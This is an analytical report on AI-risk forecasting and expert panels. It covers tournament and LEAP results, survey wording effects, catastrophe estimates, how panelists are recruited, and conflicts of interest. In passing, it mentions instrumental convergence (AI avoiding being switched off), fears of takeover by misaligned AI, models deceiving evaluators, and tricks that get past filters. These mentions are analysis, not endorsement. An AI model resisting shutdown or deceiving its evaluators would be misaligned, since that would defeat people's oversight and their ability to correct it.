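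Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The success of these rules is a weaker argument against consulting experts than it first appears, because a regulator worried about a new kind of attack has no trend to extend.

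### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament was held once, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The institute has since set up a panel that it surveys every month to track how opinions change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes the aim as mapping the full range of views among experts and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists. The others were economists, people in industry and researchers at policy think tanks.

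In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technologies where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. They had answered the same question nine months earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

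The same wave included a question about artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because the dates are conditional, the expert medians imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (80 percent times one half), not an even chance.

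AI nearly reached one forecast level before the survey closed. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, was about major risks, and most of its questions cannot be scored soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median expert estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years:

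| By the end of | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and the public's figure was 35 percent.

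In an early wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events. It then reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23 percent, as the probability of that scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out that these are different quantities. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23 percent while giving the rapid scenario no chance. The institute corrected its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*. The later AGI question avoids the problem by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

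### Eighteen months of forecasts against events

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, compared recent forecasts with events in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Some of the forecasts Todd examined were:

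| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
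| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most, so the typical panelist underestimated the results by more. Todd attributes the low forecasts to two mistakes. First, progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, because both are doublings.

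Most of these misses happened because the faster trend continued, so they are not independent evidence about who forecasts well. During such a period, whoever predicts the most progress looks the most skillful. If the trend had slowed, the same comparison would have favored the superforecasters. Company leaders always have a commercial reason to predict rapid progress, so their good results deserve the most suspicion.

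Some forecasters were also close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. The median for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60 percent and the result was 72.6. The main miss was on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI used, where the median was 62 percent and the result was 82. The FrontierMath median was higher than Todd's forecast for a year later, so the choice of forecasters matters. Todd adds that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. They underestimated what AI would be able to do more than how quickly it would change the economy.

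Superforecasters no longer always expect slower progress than experts. In LEAP's eighth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Even people known for early dates have moved them earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues called how much AI was speeding up AI research "very unexpected". The most bullish of them had given a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform teams of the best human AI researchers before 2029. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

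### The same question in different words

The estimate of 2054 comes from the latest in a series of large surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences, and the results across the series show how much a forecast can depend on the wording of a question.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. It asked some respondents when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

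An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. Respondents gave a later date for occupations, possibly because they thought of particular jobs, such as surgeon, and of everything that might keep a person in them. Depending on which question is cited, the same survey can be accurately reported as showing that AI researchers expect machines to overtake people within a generation or in the next century.

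*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites this gap but says the earlier date is for machines that can do "most human professions" as well as a typical person. The gap would be reasonable under that definition, since doing most jobs is easier than doing all of them. But the actual question about tasks was more demanding, which makes the answers inconsistent.

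A subtler change of wording also shifts the forecast dates. Researchers can name a year and ask for the probability, or name a probability and ask for the year. Someone who gives a 50 percent chance by 2050 should answer "2050" when asked for the year the chance reaches 50 percent, but the two formats produce different forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in the series, found this effect in every prediction question and in the pilot studies. A 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, published in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress* (also the title of the Delphi study on research topics described earlier), found it again for human-level AI. Neither study established which format gives more accurate answers. Grace and colleagues give each format to a random half of the respondents, which measures the effect but doesn't remove it.

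Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Researchers fit a curve to each respondent's pairs, then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgment. As with risk probabilities, using a mean instead of a median can change the combined answer a great deal.

Answers about extinction seem to depend less on wording. Grace notes in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that the median researcher gave a chance of at least 5 percent under each of four versions of the question. One badly phrased question is therefore unlikely to have produced the figure, but respondents could answer all four consistently and still be wrong.

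The forecast dates are now mostly of historical interest. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a newer survey, and its subtitle includes "sooner than we thought". But respondents answered it in December 2024, and their forecast about mathematics is already out of date. So are some forecasts from a 2025 LEAP question, on which a quarter of the experts gave AI at most a 30 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The following year, AI agents at OpenAI found a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

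Experts have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged the experts' overall pace "just right". But a regulator who concluded from this that experts were well calibrated would have been unprepared for AI progress over the next three years.

### From benchmarks to extinction

Experts gave the four AI benchmark results in the tournament probabilities 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as superforecasters did. This is limited evidence that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction, because all four results came from the same surge in language models' abilities. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI, but if they amount to a single observation, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

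Suppose a regulator initially considers the experts' 3 percent estimate of extinction risk and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent equally likely to be right, which gives an average of 1.7 percent. If the benchmark results shift the odds to 3 to 1 in the experts' favor, the average rises to 2.3 percent, and at 65 to 1 it rises to almost 3 percent. So even the reading of those results most favorable to the experts less than doubles the estimate. This calculation also assumes that whichever group is right about benchmarks is right about extinction.

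The tournament's data do not support that assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the rest. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the 38 questions also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, carbon capture and hydrogen prices, and the groups hardly differed in overall accuracy. Combining all these subjects in one score could easily have hidden a connection between accuracy on AI and views on AI risk.

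Skill at one kind of AI forecast may also not transfer to another. A person can be excellent at predicting benchmark scores and have no idea whether a very capable AI would try to take power, or whether governments would stop it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) raises a similar question about AI forecasters, which now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Nobody yet knows how quickly their advantage fades on less ordinary questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Most arguments about AI risk depend on such questions.

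The short-term record is more useful for checking the premises of risk estimates than for ranking forecasters. The skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study were less worried partly because they expected AI to take centuries to displace humans as the main force shaping the future. Each year that AI progresses faster than they predicted weakens that reason. LEAP's conditional estimates illustrate how much this matters. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. If someone accepts those figures, considers only those two scenarios, and raises their probability of rapid progress from 20 to 80 percent, their overall estimate should rise from 3.6 to 8.4 percent.

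That calculation doesn't show that the 2 and the 10 are right. A skeptic who thinks AI is safe at any speed can accept every benchmark result and keep the same estimate, but someone whose low estimate depended on slow progress would have to revise theirs.

### Catastrophe within five years

The MIT Delphi panel estimated the chances of catastrophe within five years, up to 2030, so it had less excuse than a panel forecasting for 2100 for leaving its forecasts impossible to score. It gave 18 risks at least a 10 percent chance each, so the expected number of catastrophes among them is at least 1.8, whether or not the risks are related. But the panel never said how closely it thought the risks were linked. Five years without a catastrophe would count heavily against the forecasts if the risks are independent, but hardly at all if they tend to happen together.

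Because the forecasts are conditional on business as usual, panelists could also defend a wrong forecast by pointing out that governments added new measures. Asking panelists for a second, unconditional probability would prevent this.

LEAP's answers suggest that forecasts depend heavily on how a catastrophe is defined. Its question about major harm has the same $100 billion financial threshold as the MIT scale but a much lower threshold for deaths, 50 instead of a million. LEAP's experts gave a 25 percent chance of such an event by 2031, apparently assuming that one happens by 2050. Multiplied by their 62 percent chance of one by 2050, this comes to about 16 percent. The MIT panel gave a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone. LEAP's panelists may simply be less worried, but LEAP also asked about a single event, whereas some MIT panelists added up years of ordinary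 fraud, and the MIT scale also included other kinds of damage, such as harm to democracy. The LEAP experts' median probability that a tenth of humanity would die by 2030 was between 0.08 and 1 percent.

Organizers can make five-year probabilities more informative by asking the same people questions that will be settled within a year or two. LEAP's experts, for example, expect cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 to reach $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. If a panelist is far off on such questions, readers would have some reason to discount a catastrophe estimate that rests on the same view of cybercrime, though the estimate may still be right. Organizers could also follow AI Impacts and give randomly chosen halves of the panel different wordings, one defining catastrophe by deaths and the other by financial loss.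 If the halves gave very different probabilities, readers would know not to quote either one without its definition.

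## Who is admitted to a panel as an expert

AI governance researchers mostly collect judgments that no one will ever score for accuracy, such as whether a lab should warn the government before it releases a model. They therefore can't choose panelists by past accuracy alone, and the other signs of expertise they look for affect the answers they get.

### Kinds of expertise

A regulator who needs advice on cyberattacks against hospitals could start with credentials, such as a doctorate in computer security. Credentials are easy to check, but they mostly show what someone learned years ago, and no degree covers how criminals will use AI agents. The regulator could also ask security specialists whose work they respect. Peers can judge technical work better than an outsider, though they may favor people who think as they do. A track record, such as a list of scored forecasts, is the most direct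 evidence of skill, but few specialists have one. Experience is harder to see on paper. A technician who has restored three hospitals' records after attacks may know best how long recovery takes, even without a degree or publications.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans proposed judging expertise by what people can do. Someone with contributory expertise can do a field's work, such as defending a hospital network. Someone with interactional expertise can't do the work, but has spent enough time with practitioners to discuss it as they would. Collins had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, and in 2006 he tested himself. He and a physicist answered the same questions about the field, and nine specialists tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins.

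AI governance needs interactional expertise because few people can do all the work that a rule involves. Someone who drafts an audit requirement has to understand engineers, lawyers and auditors, but doesn't need to be able to do all three jobs.

Contributory expertise doesn't require credentials. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, British government scientists told hill farmers in Cumbria how to manage sheep contaminated with radioactive caesium. The scientists understood caesium but not how hill sheep graze, so some of their advice was unworkable. They made little use of the farmers' knowledge of grazing.

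### One entry rule and four hard cases

Saeri and colleagues defined experts broadly, as people with substantial knowledge, professional experience or research contributions related to harms from AI. The rule for joining their Delphi panel was narrower. Panelists needed one of two things:

- at least two years in a relevant role, at an AI research lab, a governance or safety organization, a government AI agency or a policy think tank, or in a university post focused on AI governance or risk;
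- at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk, such as peer-reviewed papers, policy documents or widely read preprints.

Of the 272 panelists, 269 had the two years of experience, 231 had the three contributions, and 228 had both. Only three people therefore qualified through their research alone, so in practice admission depended mostly on having held a relevant job.

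An aviation safety engineer with twenty years' experience would not qualify unless they had also worked or published on AI. Excluding them is reasonable for questions about how dangerous deceptive AI systems could become, but less reasonable for questions about who should be responsible for preventing harm, because people in aviation have spent decades dividing responsibility between manufacturers, airlines and regulators.

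A content moderator who reviews violent and sexual material for a contractor would also not qualify, although the broad definition seems to cover someone whose job is to identify harm. A moderator may know which tricks get past an AI system's filters, which is relevant to one of the 24 risks, exposure to toxic content. The moderator might know nothing about arms races between AI developers, but that would not have mattered because panelists rated only the risks they knew about.

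A superforecaster with no background in AI risk would also be excluded, even though the panel's main task was to estimate probabilities. Saeri and colleagues explain that generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart, and accept that excluding them may make the panel's probabilities less well calibrated. They could have drawn on both specialist knowledge and forecasting skill by asking superforecasters to make their own estimates after reading the specialists' comments.

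An employee of an AI lab would qualify as an expert after two years, though the wording leaves unclear whether their work has to concern risk. Lab employees know things that outsiders can't easily find out, such as how long safety tests take and how often managers override them. But the panel also judged how responsible AI developers are for each risk, and lab employees have a stake in that judgment.

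Each of these people would be an expert on some of the panel's questions but not others. Separate entry rules for the questions on severity, responsibility and the vulnerability of each sector could reflect this, but a single rule for the whole questionnaire can't.

### How people reach a panel

An entry rule screens only the people who respond to recruitment. Saeri and colleagues recruited through a database of specialists, nominations by participants, a public self-nomination form and outreach through professional networks. They tracked recruitment through the database and nominations, where 163 of the 826 people they invited took part. The other 109 panelists, or 40 percent of the panel, seem to have come through the form and outreach. Their response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation.

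Snowball sampling, in which participants nominate colleagues, reaches people who are on no public list, but participants tend to nominate people who think like them. Suppose half of all hospital security specialists consider AI agents a grave threat, but 16 of the first 20 a researcher recruits do. Each of the 20 nominates two colleagues, who all join the panel, and nine in ten nominees share their nominator's view. About 46 of the 60 panelists, or 76 percent, now consider the threat grave. Tripling the panel has lowered the share only slightly from 80 percent, still far above the true figure of 50, though many readers would trust a panel of 60 more than one of 20.

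Self-nomination can bring in specialists whom neither the researchers nor their contacts know. It also attracts people who already care about the subject, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be more worried about AI than other experts. Ordinary invitations can have the same effect. If 300 of 1,000 specialists are very worried, and 20 percent of them reply but only 10 percent of the others do, the panel has 60 very worried members and 70 others. Their share rises from 30 percent in the field to 46 percent on the panel.

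Who replies depends on more than worry. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored an invitation to an AI Impacts survey. Mitchell rarely answers strangers who ask for more work, and suspected that such surveys attract junior people who get less e-mail. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had not recruited from the main conferences on AI ethics.

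Researchers who invite people they know avoid the problem of e-mailing strangers. For the 2023 survey of best practices, Schuett and colleagues picked sectors, then organizations, then experts within them, and added some individuals from elsewhere. They judged expertise by publications and roles, but acknowledge that their list was probably biased toward people they knew. This may partly explain why 55 percent of those invited replied. A high response rate makes it less likely that the respondents differ from the people on the list, but it doesn't correct for the omission of specialists the researchers had never met.

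For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field invited 1,090 people to take part. Most had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but the list also included about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. Respondents needed a year's professional experience in machine learning or one accepted paper. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, the program that paid for the study and in which Field conducted it.

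Researchers at University College London kept their own preferences almost entirely out of the selection by choosing whom to invite at random. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) listed 165,226 people who had written recent AI papers and e-mailed a random 99,516 of them in June 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analyzed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3 percent of those invited, so invitees' decisions about whether to take part could still have skewed the sample considerably.

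### Who was on five panels

| Panel | Respondents | Share of people invited | Where respondents work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 | 20% where known | 45% universities, 24% other research organizations, 5% government, 4% (nine people) leading AI companies |
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 | 55% | 25 at AGI labs, 13 in academia, 13 in civil society |
| Ojanen and colleagues, both rounds | 29 | 14% | First round: 8 academics, 7 from NGOs and think tanks, 5 EU policymakers, 2 from industry |
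| Field | 111 | 10% | 66% academic AI researchers, 16% industry, 9% AI safety |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | 4% | 77% universities and research organizations, 23% industry or government |

Readers can't tell from the label "expert opinion" where a study's participants work. In a 2023 study of what AGI labs should do, about half of the participants worked at such a lab. A 2024 panel on European AI rules had only two members from industry.

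Saeri and colleagues recruited panelists from 37 countries, but 79 percent of the 211 who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Three were in Latin America or the Caribbean, and two were in Africa. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues reached further, with 17 percent of respondents in low- and middle-income countries, although it was available only in English. Region probably matters most for questions about who will suffer. A panelist in Nairobi asked how vulnerable the financial sector is to fraud might think of people who keep their savings on a mobile phone, but hardly anyone on the MIT panel was in a position to raise this in the comments.

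Men made up 68 percent of the MIT panel and 81 percent of the London survey's sample. In the London survey, 8 percent of women and 4 percent of men wrote that bias was what most worried them about AI. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall share would rise from 4.5 to about 6 percent, which would move bias from eighth to fifth among the most common worries if the other worries' shares stayed the same.

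### When the make-up of a panel changes its answers

Schuett and colleagues asked whether labs should notify a government body before they deploy a powerful model. On the scale from -2 to 2, lab staff averaged 0.5, civil society 1.0 and academics 1.5. Lab staff supported letting rival labs examine their models more than the other groups did, averaging 1.2, compared with 0.3 for academics and 0.2 for civil society. The groups were too small for either difference to be statistically significant. If the differences are real, a panel of only academics would have ranked notifying the government among the better-supported practices, while a panel of only lab staff would have ranked it near the bottom.

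The large share of lab staff nevertheless had little effect on the overall results. Giving the three sectors equal weight would raise the average for notifying the government from 0.9 to 1.0 and lower the average for scrutiny by rivals from 0.7 to about 0.6. But reweighting cannot show how people who were not surveyed would have answered in 2023, such as the specialists in aviation and nuclear safety whom Schuett and colleagues suggest including in future studies.

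Composition made a much larger difference in Field's survey. Respondents rated statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
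| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

A panel with nine academics for every safety researcher would, on average, slightly agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.1), while a panel with equal numbers of each would clearly disagree (2.4). A journalist could therefore report opposite conclusions about what experts think, depending on whom the researcher recruited. The last two statements are safer to quote because all three groups leaned the same way.

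The safety researchers' averages almost certainly come from only seven respondents, because all nine that Field reports are multiples of one-seventh. Most of the seven were probably from one fellowship. The averages are good evidence that a small, close-knit group thinks differently from machine-learning academics, but weak evidence of how much safety researchers in general differ from those academics.

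Field thinks unfamiliarity explains much of the skepticism about AI risk. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. In Collins and Evans's terms, many people who contribute to machine learning could not hold a conversation about AI safety. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about machine-learning concepts such as Markov random fields, so neither group was expert in everything relevant.

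The evidence that unfamiliarity causes skepticism is weak, however. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was -0.23, so each accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The cause could also run the other way, because people who find an argument plausible are more likely to read about it. Nor does a link between knowledge and belief show that the belief is true, since people who know a lot about astrology tend to trust horoscopes, just as people who know a lot about immunology tend to trust vaccines. Field also had respondents read a short text, in most cases a warning about AI or other technology, and their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether unfamiliarity explains the skepticism, but the result doesn't favor that explanation.

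On the MIT panel, only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, while all 272 panelists chose the risks that concerned them most. Three risks were in the top five for both severity and concern: weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and dangerous capabilities. The other two were competitive dynamics and false information for severity, and disinformation campaigns and the loss of a shared sense of reality for concern.

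This contrast can't show whether specialists and non-specialists disagree, since the two groups also answered different questions. Specialists may rate their own subject as more severe because they know more about it, or because people choose to study what already frightens them. The choice of raters could change the average a great deal. The 120 panelists who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 percent on average. If the other 152 had put it at 5 percent, the whole panel's average would have been about 12 percent. Researchers could test whether the groups disagree by having everyone rate the same few risks and comparing the answers of those who claim expertise with those who don't.

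### What AI researchers in general worry about

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, first published as *Visions, values, voices* (2025), shows how far specialists in AI risk differ from the much larger group of AI researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6 percent, followed by other misuse (9.9 percent) and misinformation (8.8 percent). Only 3.4 percent of answers were about existential risk, which they call a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers.

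The 3 percent for existential risk in the survey's abstract depends on how the researchers drew their categories. They separately counted alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and the loss of human agency (1.0 percent). One answer in the safety category was that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready". Adding these four categories to existential risk gives 12 percent, more than malicious use. This is an upper limit for the five together, because one answer could count in up to three categories, and some answers had little to do with catastrophe. Still, the survey is weaker evidence that AI researchers ignore the dangers of advanced AI than the 3 percent suggests.

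Worrying most about a risk is also different from thinking it likely. A researcher can give human extinction a 5 percent chance, as the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey did, and still worry more about misinformation because it is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for such probabilities at all, because doing so treats AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* partly accepts this objection, describing its respondents as experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, but well placed to make educated guesses.

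O'Donovan and colleagues expected the people closest to AI to be the least certain about it, as sociologists have found with other technologies, and conclude that their results support this. The results show that AI researchers have many different worries, but a group can hold a wide range of views even if each member is certain. When asked what data companies should be allowed to train models on, 5 percent of the AI researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25 percent of the British public in an earlier poll.

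AI researchers are a good guide to public opinion on some questions but not others. Only 9 percent of them thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the British public in 2023. But when both groups chose possible harms from a list, they had the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

### A field that trains and recognizes its own experts

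Safety researchers differ from other AI researchers partly because many entered the field by a different route. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) trace how several overlapping groups merged into one community from the early 2000s onward. Some members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some from longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. Others studied threats to humanity's survival. Ahmed and colleagues argue that four activities hold the community together: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

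They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, follows debates on the community's forums and reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about machines more capable than people. The student then takes a job at an AI company and reads safety papers posted on the same forums. After two years there, the student would probably qualify for the MIT panel. The community would have supplied the career advice, the reading and the colleagues who vouch for the student's work.

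On this account, members earn authority largely through one another's recognition of their forum posts and forecasts, as well as their papers. The MIT entry rule relies partly on such recognition, since it accepts preprints that show "evidence of community uptake".

Critics infer that the field's idea of danger is too narrow. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites Ahmed and colleagues in arguing that people in this culture treat safety mainly as the technical problem of aligning AI and understand it in terms of existential risk. A panel recruited from this community might never discuss biased lending software or the treatment of workers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines a broader definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Under this definition, someone who studies biased lending is as much a safety expert as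 someone who studies deceptive models, and has the same claim to a place on a panel.

The criticism that panels are too narrow applies to some more than others. Schuett and colleagues looked for people with a record in AGI safety and governance. On the much broader MIT panel, 100 members claimed expertise in discrimination and 125 in AI systems that pursue their own goals.

A research community's shared background doesn't show whether its claims are true. Cancer researchers train together, cite one another and compete for the same grants, but that isn't a reason to think they are wrong about cancer. Shared training does make agreement weaker evidence, though, because people who learned from the same sources are more likely to make the same mistakes.

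Defenders can reply that a new field has to rely on the few people who know it. Schuett and colleagues say that their list of 92 included a large share of the leading experts in a small field. Some people appear in more than one study, which supports this reply. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, for example, led the elicitations on cyberattacks and also co-wrote the MIT study, many of whose co-authors were panelists. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own institutions outside academia, which had long dismissed the subject as fringe. They could hardly have waited for universities to certify experts in it. The article also suggests that they gave up some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks.

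The AI safety community is also less uniform than its critics suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. Many still thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but the experts were split on many other important questions. This disagreement does not show that they represent people outside the field.

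The argument that the field is small works for questions that only this field studies, such as how to test whether a model is deceiving its evaluators, but it is weak for much of what Schuett and colleagues asked about. A quarter of their respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, though many people at banks and insurers practice it. Board committees, internal audits and background checks are also long-established practices. The researchers could have asked AI specialists about models and specialists from other industries about how to run a company.

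### Conflicts of interest

Many of the people who know most about AI companies work for them. An employee may oppose a rule because it would be expensive for the employer, or because the employee has tried something similar and seen it fail, and readers can't tell which from the ratings alone. In the 2023 survey, lab staff were less supportive than other respondents of notifying governments and of pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities, which is consistent with self-interest. But they were more supportive of letting rivals inspect their models, which self-interest doesn't obviously explain.

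Researchers can reduce the problem by asking lab employees what a rule would cost and how it could go wrong, but leaving others to judge whether it is worth the cost. They can also publish each sector's answers separately, as Schuett and colleagues did, if each sector has enough panelists. Saeri and colleagues had nine panelists from leading AI companies for 24 risks, which was too few for a useful comparison.

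Regulators also have interests that could affect their answers. On enforcement, the European panel agreed most strongly that the authorities need sufficient resources, and some of the people Ojanen and colleagues invited worked in the European Commission department responsible for digital policy. This conflict of interest does not explain the result, because 15 of the 18 people who answered rated resources as important. Even if all five policymakers on the panel were among those 15, so were 10 of the other 13 respondents.

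The small number of industry members is a bigger concern for the panel's ranking of seven emerging issues in AI governance, in which making sure that regulation does not stifle innovation came last. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that the low ranking may reflect who was on the panel.

Some panelists benefit if people take AI risks more seriously. Employees of Credo AI and Trustible, which sell software for managing AI risks, co-wrote the MIT study, as did employees of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI. Safety organizations that depend on donations have a similar incentive. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panelists may have commercial or policy interests, and argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limits the effect. Anonymity removes the pressure to please an employer, but aggregation only dilutes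 a bias that a few panelists have, not one that most of them share.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the MIT study and reviewed its design, and two of the listed authors work there. The panel rated finance as one of the most vulnerable sectors and assigned the main responsibility to AI developers and governments rather than to companies that use AI, such as banks. That result suits a bank, but two people could hardly have produced it on a panel of 272. The bank had more scope to influence the results by reviewing the design, because the choice of sectors and the definition of responsibility affected every answer. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence how they collected, analyzed or reported the data. Publishing the bank's comments on the design would let readers see whether it asked for changes.

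## Expert panels compared with consulting affected communities

Being a dialysis patient would not have qualified someone for the MIT panel, although a patient can die if an attack on a hospital causes them to miss treatment. Researchers can reach such people through community consultation, but critics suspect that AI safety and governance researchers would rather ask experts.

### Do researchers prefer expert panels?

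The most direct evidence comes from *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, then interviewed 17 of them. Most came through a conference that brings the two fields together. By main subject, 32 of the 93 were technical researchers, 25 worked on governance, 10 were philosophers, and 26 were "sociotechnical" researchers, who study how AI and people affect one another.

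The questions were about "human research", meaning any research that collects data directly from people, such as interviews, surveys, experiments and fieldwork. Researchers in every group thought they should do more of it than they did. Sociotechnical researchers did more of it than technical and governance researchers, and also wanted to do more.

Participants then rated methods for dealing with four risks. Some methods involved people, such as testing a feature with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark. Bo and colleagues estimated how much more useful participants found the methods that involved people. Their estimates imply these differences, in points on a five-step scale:

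| Risk | Sociotechnical | Governance | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring (current, high risk) | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Human extinction (future, high risk) | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
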